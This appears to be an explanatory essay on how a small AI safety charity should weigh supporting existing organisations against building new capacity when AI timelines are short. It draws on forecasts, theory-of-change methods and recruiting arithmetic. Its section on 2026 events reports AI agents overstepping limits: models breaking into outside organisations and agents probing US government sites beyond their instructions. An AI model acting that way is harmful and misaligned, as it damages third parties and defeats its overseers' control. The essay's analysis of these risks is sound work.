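# How a small AI safety group should choose its work when timelines are short: strengthening existing organisations or building new capacity

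## What a small group is choosing between

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm through misuse, careless development or loss of control. Researchers, company staff and civil servants do much of this work. Small advocacy groups do some of it too, usually with a few employees, some volunteers and very little money. Such a group has to choose between strengthening existing organisations, by giving them money, labour or introductions, and building something new, such as a training course, a lobbying operation or a public campaign. The choice is harder for a group that thinks transformative AI is only one to five years away.

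Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could do most office and laboratory work more cheaply than people would probably count. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone of this sort will arrive, and a useful one gives probabilities for several dates, such as 25% within one year and 60% within three. The lag of an activity is the time from its start to its first useful effect. For example, the lag for AI safety legislation in California was at least nineteen months. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in February 2024, the governor vetoed it, and a second bill became law only in September 2025, according to *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours.

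Direct work reduces risk by itself, as when a researcher tests whether a new model can break into computer networks. Capacity building increases how much direct work others can do, as when a course trains that researcher. The two can overlap. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* points out that Wiener's vetoed AI safety bill was probably many policymakers' first contact with the subject, so it built some capacity even though it failed as direct work.

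Every comparison also depends on a group's counterfactual share, the part of a result that would not have happened without the group. BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of these full-time workers 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's share is equivalent to nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

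### The other actors, and the events of 2026

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build the most capable systems and decide when to train and release them. Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test those systems or inspect the companies' safety practices. Research and policy organisations such as GovAI and IAPS study how governments might respond. Training programmes bring in new people. MATS prepares researchers, BlueDot teaches beginners and the Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists. Campaign groups include PauseAI, which wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced development, and The Midas Project, which watches for companies that weaken their safety policies. Much of the money comes from a few funders, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, according to 80,000 Hours. Legislatures can bind the companies by law, as California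 and New York have begun to do.

Events in 2026 have made the choice more pressing. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own models had broken into outside organisations (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*). In August ABC News reported that OpenAI had halted some of its training (*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026), and Anthropic did the same within weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months, hours after disclosing that its agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had acted beyond their instructions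 while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) and pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

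These are modest slowdowns. Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted by WPXI. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later models, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Meanwhile METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The case for outside groups doing anything at all rests on the premise, stated by Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

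### Theories of change

A theory of change sets out the steps from what a group does to the result it wants, with the assumption behind each step. A list of courses and meetings is only a work plan. Inputs (money and staff hours) support activities (a weekly evening course), which produce outputs (30 people finish the course), which lead to outcomes (five of them take jobs testing AI systems). The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to evaluation, adds a last stage, impact, for the long-term result. It also places assumptions between the stages: that certain people take up the offer, that they then behave differently, and that the new behaviour does some good.

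The idea comes from programme evaluation, the branch of social research that tests whether public and charitable programmes work. *TOC Origins*, a short history of the term, traces the idea from Kirkpatrick's late-1950s model for judging training through "logframes", charts that connect a programme's inputs to its long-term goals. Carol Weiss made the phrase popular in 1995, in a chapter for the Aspen Institute about programmes in poor American neighbourhoods. She argued that evaluators struggled with such programmes partly because the sponsors had never spelt out how they expected change to happen.

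In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss broke a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people into fifteen small steps. The scheme's sponsors believe that the young people lack work habits and skills. Among other steps, the young people must hear of the course, sign up, attend, learn, look for work, find employers who will hire them, and stay in the job. Several of these steps commonly fail, and even the best schemes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. That is less surprising given that if each of fifteen steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about one time in five.

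She also said the sponsors might have misidentified the cause. If the local economy has few entry-level jobs, training applicants better makes little difference. Almost the same objection applies to courses in AI safety.

More immediately, writing the chain down may help members of a small group discover that they disagree. Weiss imagined a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection and works under a supervisor who wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers. Their efforts could cancel out. So could those of a volunteer who wants to shame an AI company in public and a colleague who hopes to advise that company in private.

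### One group and four routes

From here on, the example is an invented group with three paid staff, 40 volunteers and $300,000 a year. It is based in a US state capital and is a tax-exempt charity, which limits how much it may lobby. Its budget comes to $100,000 per employee before rent, travel or grants, so it can give very little money away. The group's planning horizon is the time left in which its work can still affect the outcome. When a calculation needs a timeline, the group uses one of two sets of weights on that horizon. The "short" weights put 25% on one year, 35% on three years and 40% on five. The "wide" weights halve those figures and put the remaining 50% on fifteen years. Both sets are illustrations, not forecasts.

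Weiss noticed that the sponsors of neighbourhood programmes assumed about half a million dollars a year per community would make a significant difference, although the War on Poverty had spent far more at its peak. For that to be true, the money had to influence something larger, such as other agencies' budgets or local leaders' decisions. The example group has less money, and each of its routes likewise works only if a larger organisation changes what it does as a result.

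The UK government guide recommends that planners also write a "negative programme theory", a list of all the reasons the steps might not happen. In each of the four chains below, bold marks the link that looks most likely to fail.

Support for an existing organisation is the simplest route to describe. Take an evaluator with more work than it can handle:

A small group could use its staff and volunteer hours to run an existing evaluator's events and bookkeeping. This helps only if the evaluator can brief, supervise and use the helpers. Its specialists can then spend more hours on tests, which will make a difference if companies and legislators act on the results.

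Busy organisations often have plenty of willing people but lack people with particular skills or experience. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career staff and few seasoned managers. Thousands of people applied for one round of IAPS's three-month policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people responded when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship. One experienced event manager might help such an organisation a great deal, while forty volunteers with general skills could easily take up more of its managers' time than they save.

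A talent pipeline adds people to the field:

A small group can spend staff hours and money on a course with mentors, which is meant to produce graduates who can do the work. For the course to help, **an organisation must hire those graduates when it would otherwise have hired someone weaker or nobody**, and they must do useful work before the time horizon ends.

Some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. The gap between the best candidate and the next is often large. A course that adds another twenty average applicants therefore has a counterfactual share near zero, but a course that produces one person whom an evaluator had been unable to find may justify the whole effort. The group will not know in advance which kind of course it is running, and Weiss's question about missing jobs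 fully applies here.

For regulatory advocacy, living in a state capital is an advantage:

Staff spend their hours meeting with lawmakers and their aides, drafting text and giving testimony. For this work to change what companies do, a legislator must introduce a bill, **the bill must survive committees, industry opposition and the governor**, and an agency must enforce the law.

80,000 Hours observes that opponents sometimes have a dozen opportunities to kill a bill, and that when a bill does pass, several groups claim part of the credit. The early steps, such as getting a hearing or a meeting, have become easier. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of METR and Apollo Research testified to a US Senate subcommittee about rogue AI agents. The newsletter thezvi relays the account of Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development, who arrived in Washington to meet one member of Congress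 and found about six coming through the room with questions. But access has become easier for other groups too, including industry lobbyists, and if a meeting is easy to get, another group may have held it anyway.

Pressure on companies and the public makes the most use of volunteers:

Volunteers can put their hours into protests, letters, boycotts and scorecards of company behaviour. These are meant to generate press coverage and worry customers, employees and voters, so that **executives change a decision that they would otherwise have kept** and the change lasts.

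PauseAI's *Theory of Change* is a real and longer example of such a chain. The group plans to grow its membership, protest, lobby and inform the public until politicians negotiate an international treaty, or until one of the few companies that all advanced chips depend on cuts off supply. It does not expect a local pause to come first, because companies and countries are racing each other. A rally outside a state capitol is therefore many steps away from either result.

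Public opinion is less of an obstacle than it may seem. thezvi cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The same post quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a steep rise, so support is broad but the issue is not yet a high priority. Company concessions can also lapse. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 that halted the company's use of AI for military targeting, but Google has since announced full cooperation with the US government on "all lawful purposes". In 2026, OpenAI paused after misconduct by its own agents, and Amodei denied that any incident lay behind Anthropic's delay in November. Campaigners may have made those decisions easier, but the companies' accounts don't show by how much.

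### Time and room

New capacity takes time to produce results. Suppose the group needs six months to set up its course, and graduates need six months to find jobs and another year to become productive. That is a two-year lag, and on the short weights there is a 25% chance that the horizon ends first. The company pauses barely change this, since a six-week delay at one company is short compared with two years.

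Help for a working organisation could have an effect within weeks, because the organisation already has staff, methods and a reputation. But the organisation may be unable to absorb the help, which would then have no effect however much time remains. The example group cannot find out how long it has, but it could find out with a few phone calls whether an evaluator within reach wants a part-time bookkeeper, and who would supervise one.

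## From a forecast to a planning horizon

Forecasters disagree about how long the example group has, partly because they are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, uses several milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is harder still, because it must beat the best human experts at virtually every task, and it could automate all white-collar work.

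Superintelligence is a looser word. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a post on his newsletter *Don’t Worry About the Vase*, that people typically use it to mean AI that can do approximately everything better than a person. The table also includes a forecast from Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, and one from an Anthropic cofounder, relayed by Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours podcast *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

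| Event | Forecast | Made in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's own figure) | April 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo's own figure) | August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under | November 2026 | Mowshowitz |
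| Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 | November 2026 | Jurkovic |
| AI that improves itself with no humans involved | As soon as 2027 | October 2026 | Rodriguez |

How much the definitions matter depends on what a forecaster expects after the first milestone. Most people in the table expect recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. If they are right, a company with automated researchers will soon reach the other milestones, and changing the definition moves the date by months. Someone who expects firms, courts and hospitals to adopt AI slowly could place an automated coder and a transformed economy decades apart. No row in the table gives a date for transformative AI itself.

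Even when they define the event the same way, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures team give different odds for it in the same year. The team's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a forecast without that assumption should be somewhat later.

### How far to trust the forecasts

The November forecasts rely heavily on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that their estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and that Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks. The redaction is unfortunate because the bottlenecks will determine whether the acceleration continues.

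Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI and projected it forward in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use one company's data or workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. The team also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought any such errors very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

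The forecasts have also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Their most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred three months later. Kokotajlo then moved his date for the superhuman researcher about a year earlier. The example group needs six months just to set up a course, so it can't redesign its programme after every update.

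The recent record is one reason to take the fast forecasts seriously anyway. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. However, this is a single period, and a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI capabilities improve while being right about how long society takes to change.

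Company leaders often avoid giving dates. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors to expect more acceleration over the next twelve months. Both remarks come from *2027*, a piece in the personal newsletter therandomarchivist. Neither remark includes a date for when the process would no longer involve people. The Anthropic cofounder named 2027, but only as the earliest possible year.

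Even among people who worry about AI takeover, only a minority expect it within a few months. Mother Jones reports that most of the AI safety community still expects the extreme risks to be a few years away.

### When influence runs out

A group that plans to finish its work by the forecast date for superintelligence may finish too late, even if the forecast is correct. Jurkovic's median for superintelligence is early 2028, but he thinks the time for action is much shorter. He argues that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend), avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months.

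Mowshowitz lists six things a timeline might date, from the development of a particular system to the death of everyone. The nearest to a planning horizon is the "point of no return", after which human decisions can't in practice change the outcome. He expects people to lose that influence gradually. He considers a point of no return in 2027 realistic but unlikely, even though he gives nearly even odds to a superhuman AI researcher that year. So two people who roughly agree on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive can still disagree about the planning horizon.

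Some routes may also stop working sooner than others. Employees can influence a company because it needs their work, and Rodriguez warns company staff in *It's still up to us in 2027* that their voice matters only until AI can do their job. A campaign that depends on employees would then have a shorter horizon than a state law, which could still bind a company with no human researchers if an agency were able to enforce it.

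A planning horizon can also extend beyond the milestone. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how slower progress after AI research is automated could leave an extended period in which people can use controlled, human-level AI systems to work on safety. A deliberate slowdown could also add time, and a group that campaigns for one is trying to lengthen everybody's horizon, including its own.

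### The survival curve

A single curve can hold all of this uncertainty. The survival curve S(t) gives the chance that the planning horizon T is longer than some time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

S starts at 100% and never rises. If an activity has a lag of L, then S(L) is the chance that the activity starts to have an effect before the horizon ends.

With the example group's short weights, the curve stays at 100% for the first year, then drops to 75%, to 40% at three years and to zero at five. With the wide weights, it drops to 87.5% at one year, 70% at three and 50% at five, then stays there until it drops to zero at fifteen. A more realistic curve would decline gradually, but the steps make the arithmetic easy.

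The area under the curve is the average horizon, which is 3.3 years on the short weights and 9.15 on the wide ones. The area to the right of L is the average time left once an activity has begun to work. For the course with a two-year lag, this is 1.55 years on the short weights, so the lag takes up more than half of the average horizon. On the wide weights it is about 7.3 years, a loss of about a fifth. A break-even formula can then give the number of graduates that would make up for the delay.

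The fifteen-year case contributes 7.5 of the 9.15 years in the wide average, even though there is a 50% chance that the horizon is five years or less. A group that compared its options only by their averages would mostly be planning for the fifteen-year case.

A group can build its own weights by asking when each route would stop making a difference and how likely each date is, but it also has to decide how much to trust the fast forecasters. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a horizon of about one year if they are right, and almost no chance if they are wrong. A group that gives them a 40% chance of being right should then put 24% on the one-year horizon, close to the 25% in the short weights. A group that gives them a 20% chance should put 12% on it, close to the wide weights. Two colleagues could easily differ by that much.

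### Probability times leverage

The most likely timeline is not always the best one to plan for. Forethought recommends considering both the probability of each timeline and the leverage people would have on it, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that timeline turned out to be true. Its note estimates only the leverage, for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have developed it, with no binding international agreement in place. The safety community will have more money than it can spend well. If it arrives by 2035, governments and businesses will have had almost a decade to get used to AI, and there is a substantial chance that China will lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and the safety community will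 have had nearly twenty more years to think and save money.

For work meant to prevent AI takeover, Forethought multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of a future without takeover. It estimates that this future is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a fast transition is more likely to leave a few people controlling most of the world's resources. It also estimates that the 2035 future is worth 55–90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045. Work on the 2027 timeline might therefore have to reduce takeover risk by as much as 1.5 percentage points to match the value of a one-point reduction on the 2035 timeline.

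Which timeline a team should plan for can depend on how likely each one is. If a team could reduce risk by two points on the 2027 timeline and one point on the 2035 timeline, applying the middle of the range, 40%, raises the 2035 figure to 1.4. Planning for 2027 is then better if the dates are equally likely (2 to 1.4), but planning for 2035 is better if that date is twice as likely (2.8 to 2).

Work aimed at short timelines may reduce risk more than work aimed at longer ones, because the danger is probably greater and governments and philanthropists will have had less time to start working on it. But longer timelines give resources more time to grow. The effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six.

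These considerations affect workers and funders differently. Researchers and policymakers who already know the subject can start at once, and Forethought finds it plausible that they should focus on short timelines, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars until new projects and researchers are ready. Forethought therefore thinks efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work at the shorter end and funding at the longer end. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup that uses AI, probably has the most leverage on timelines of ten years or more.

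The example group doesn't fit neatly into either category. It has too little money to count as a funder, and most of its 40 volunteers would have to learn the subject first. Its closest equivalent to one of Forethought's direct workers is a staff member who already knows the state's legislators.

Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The 30–50% figure depends on contestable political judgements, including how much worse the future would be under Chinese influence. Someone who made those judgements differently could rank the dates differently. Although the METR report came out ten months later, it mainly changes the probability of each date and leaves the leverage estimates largely unchanged.

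### The case for moving now

Claire Zabel runs a team at Coefficient Giving that looks for projects that would help most if transformative AI comes soon, according to the funder's profile, *Claire Zabel*. According to Rodriguez's summary of her advice, dated 30 November 2026, Zabel thinks most people should influence AI companies (as employees or from outside), influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that can produce useful results quickly. Rodriguez's examples include testing models at METR and pushing for state laws with groups such as Encode. Rodriguez also discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of 80,000 Hours and funds some of the groups she mentions.

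Zabel argues for switching to AI safety quickly. If someone has a year and the switch takes three months, nine useful months remain, and waiting one more month would use up a ninth of them, or about 11%. Rodriguez adds that people fairly often drop out once they see how much work the switch involves, so three months may be optimistic. If the switch took six months, a month's delay would use up a sixth of the useful time.

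The result depends mostly on the twelve months. With the short weights, a three-month switch leaves an average of 36.6 useful months, and a month's delay removes less than 3% of them. With the wide weights, it removes less than 1%. These figures treat every useful month as equally valuable, so a group that expects much more leverage in 2027 should value the early months more highly. Even so, a group that isn't certain of a one-year horizon can reasonably take a few weeks to find out whether its plan makes sense.

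Jurkovic goes further than Zabel. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months and should probably switch to pressing AI companies or lobbying governments for a pause or a sharp slowdown. Following this advice would rule out the example group's course, because its graduates need two years to become productive. But if his horizon is too short, the group would have given up the course unnecessarily.

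### If institutions slow things down

Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues expect a slower transformation. In the founding statement of their new research organisation, STABL, they predict that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society can use them. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still need clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks.

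They also doubt many forecasts of recursive self-improvement. AI has progressed fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they see its performance on open-ended tasks falling further behind. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They add that people who study recursive self-improvement tend to share contested assumptions, and so may all make the same mistake.

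The doubts about AI research matter more for the planning horizon than the clinical trials do. If the decisive events happen inside a few companies that can use a new model as soon as it is ready, hospitals could take twenty years to adopt AI without giving a safety group any extra time. But if AI can't do open-ended research, those events will come later too. METR's estimate doesn't settle whether it can, because METR measured progress on well-specified tests. STABL plans to repeat its experiment regularly with better models, so the example group could use the results when it revises its weights.

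If Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues are right, the horizon may extend many years past the milestones in the table. Training courses and junior politicians would have time to become useful, and the wide weights would be more accurate. The most useful kind of work might also change. STABL considers resilience, the ability to limit harm when other defences fail, the most neglected part of AI safety. A group in a state capital could ask the state's hospitals and water utilities how they would keep running through a cyberattack by AI agents. Since agents have already broken into outside organisations, the answers would be useful even on a short horizon.

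Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about 2027, has a test that suits both views. He rejects any plan that assumes more time than there may be if the crucial events come in 2027, and any plan that would fail, with no fallback, if they come later. For the example group, this favours starting with work that produces results quickly, such as helping an evaluator that has agreed to supervise the group. Each month of that help is useful whichever weights turn out to be more accurate. The course could be the fallback, but the group would have to start it before knowing whether it will need one.

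## When recruiting others beats doing the work yourself

The example group's course would take staff away from work they could do now so that its graduates might do more work later. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, uses the multiplier argument to explain why this can be worthwhile. Someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's life, instead of spending that time on direct work, almost doubles what they achieve over a lifetime, because two people now work on the problem. Bergal concludes that many of the people now taking jobs at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and GovAI would do more good by helping to start a capacity-building organisation.

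Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and funds MATS and BlueDot, so she is recommending the kind of work she pays for. She also admits she has no rigorous way to compare it with direct work. When she put her conclusion to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, he replied that he didn't know how many of these people had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it.

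The argument assumes the recruit is about as good at the work as the recruiter. Most of the example group's volunteers would give up little by recruiting, since they don't yet know the subject, and they might well find people better than themselves. The staff member who knows the state's legislators would give up more, and would struggle to find someone else with the same contacts.

The recruit must also be someone who would not have entered the field anyway. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety sped things up by about six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have reached the field eventually without the grant and fellowship that helped him. In cases like these, a recruiter adds some months of work to the field, much less than a career.

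Finally, enough time must remain for recruits to become useful. When a reader asked Bergal whether short timelines should favour direct work, she answered that people often start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved, so most capacity building still looks very good to her even on very short timelines. She made an exception for some work with much younger people, such as high school students. Her answer is based on cases she has seen, and testing it requires some arithmetic.

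### The break-even horizon

A useful person-year is one year of competent full-time safety work. Suppose someone with a planning horizon of T years stops direct work for s years to recruit, then goes back to it. They give up s useful person-years, or T if the horizon ends before they finish recruiting. They bring in n people, who start useful work L years after the recruiting began and continue until the horizon ends. Each recruit therefore works for T − L years, or not at all if L is longer than T.

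Another number, q, allows for recruits who would have come anyway or who are less able than the recruiter. It is their counterfactual share multiplied by their productivity relative to the recruiter's. If the recruits are just as productive but half of them would have joined regardless, q is 0.5. The gain from recruiting, compared with direct work, is then:

gain = q·n·max(0, T − L) − min(T, s)

On any horizon longer than s, recruiting and direct work are equally good when q·n·(T − L) = s. Rearranging this gives the break-even horizon:

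T = L + s/(q·n)

The recruits have to arrive, which takes L years, and then work long enough to repay the recruiter's lost time.

Take some invented inputs: one year of recruiting (s = 1), two recruits (n = 2), q = 0.5 and a lag of 1.5 years. The two recruits together count as one full worker, who needs a year to repay the year the recruiter lost, so the break-even horizon is 2.5 years. If the horizon turns out to be one year, the recruiter has lost the whole year and gained nothing. If it is three years the gain is 0.5 useful person-years, and if it is five the gain is 2.5. On the short weights the average is:

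25% × (−1) + 35% × 0.5 + 40% × 2.5 = +0.925

With the wide weights, the average is about 6.7, but 6.25 of that comes from the fifteen-year case, in which the recruits would have to stay in the field for more than thirteen years.

With these inputs, Bergal's answer is right for horizons of three and five years but wrong for one year. Bergal also counts her "less than a year" from a person's first involvement, whereas L starts when the recruiter does, so L includes any time spent setting up a programme. Even if L were only six months, it would take four such recruits, rather than two, to make up for a year of recruiting before a one-year horizon ended.

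The table changes the number of recruits and the lag one at a time.

| Inputs | Break-even horizon (years) | Gain at 1 year | Gain at 3 years | Gain at 5 years | Average on the short weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (n = 2, L = 1.5) | 2.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +0.925 |
| Twice the recruits (n = 4) | 2 | −1 | +2 | +6 | +2.85 |
| Half the recruits (n = 1) | 3.5 | −1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.04 |
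| Half the lag (L = 0.75) | 1.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | +3.25 | +1.55 |
| Twice the lag (L = 3) | 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |

The lag matters more if the main worry is a very short horizon, because the break-even horizon can't fall below the lag however many people a programme recruits. On longer horizons the number of recruits matters more, and across the short weights as a whole, doubling it helps about three times as much as halving the lag. Doubling the lag, though, does slightly more harm than halving the number of recruits. Because q and n appear only as a product, a course can also improve its result without growing, by choosing people who would otherwise never have joined.

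The same method gives a target number of graduates for the example group's course, which has a two-year lag. If all three staff spent a year on the course and would otherwise have done competent safety work, they would give up three useful person-years. On the short weights, an average of 1.55 years remains after the lag, so with q at 0.5, about four graduates would have to go into safety work to make up for the lost time, while on the wide weights one would be enough.

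Recruits like Brewer, whose entry into the field others only sped up, need a different calculation. If two recruits are as good as the recruiter but would have arrived six months later anyway, they add one useful person-year between them. That exactly makes up for the year the recruiter spent, on any horizon of two years or more, and a longer horizon doesn't increase the gain. Whether a programme changes careers or only brings them forward therefore matters a great deal on a long horizon but hardly at all on a two-year one, because the recruits would then have only six months to work in either case.

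### When to build and when to work

Several writers have asked how a whole movement, rather than one person, should divide its effort between recruiting and direct work over time. Their answers depended heavily on how far away they thought AI was.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued for building capacity first. His model is a qualitative list of reasons why an hour of work can be worth more at one date than another. One reason to delay direct work is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone could spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then learn that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Other work is more valuable the earlier it happens, and Ord's examples are correcting a movement's direction, acquiring skills or influence,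 and growth, since early members can bring in later ones. He also noted that some research has to be done in stages, so it can't all be left until the end, though he was least certain about this.

Ord thought it quite plausible that doing specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later, and that an hour spent on growth could produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended more work on growth and direction over the next decade, followed by a greater focus on direct research in later decades.

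That advice assumes that most of the risk is decades away. Ord cited a survey in which the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040 among experts and 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 10% a year takes 24 years to become ten times larger, and one that grows by 25% a year takes about ten. In three years, the same rates would make it only 1.3 to 2 times larger. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for an evaluator testing AI agents that have already broken into other organisations. On a horizon of one to five years, Ord's reasoning therefore supports direct work much more strongly than his conclusion did.

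In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) assumed that nobody knows when AI will arrive, and compared safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. His main assumption is that extra work has diminishing returns. He argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources they put in. The value of an extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that anyone does before the deadline. An early deadline leaves time for less work, so each unit counts for more.

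To compare the direct value of work on early and late AI, Cotton-Barratt multiplied three ratios: how likely early AI is relative to late AI, how relevant today's work is to each, and how much more work the late problem will eventually receive. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians gave:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

So work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though early AI was much less likely. Cotton-Barratt then built a growth model, in which 1% more work now means 1% more at every later date. In that model, the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received, and not on the deadline. The medians gave work aimed at early AI a relative value of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at late AI about 1.5 times as valuable.

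He designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Only eight people estimated the first ratio, and only five estimated each of the others. Changing only the ratio of total work from the lowest estimate (1.4) to the highest (30) moves the direct-value result from about 0.5 to 9.9. A group with short timelines would also reject the 0.22. If early and late AI were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, even the growth model would favour work aimed at early AI by three to one.

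*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder with about $4 billion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most tasks. Each year the funder can invest money, spend it on research or spend it on influence over AI developers. Doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, or 1.15 times as much new influence. Accumulated research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Cook and Corlouer searched for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success across the possible dates for AGI.

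Their best guesses implied that funders should spend 5% to 35% of their capital each year. They thought funders were spending at most 3%. The 35% rate applied when safety was hard and the median date for AGI was 2030. They found only a few cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should save money in case it arrives late.

Cook and Corlouer's appendix comes closer to the example group's choice. It replaces money with capacity, meaning people, skills and trust, which grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The funder can "crunch" by using up capacity on direct work. That work loses about 40% of its usefulness each year. With a median date of 2030, the best plan crunches between 5% and 10% of capacity a year and leaves the rest to grow. With later dates, it crunches no more than about 3% a year.

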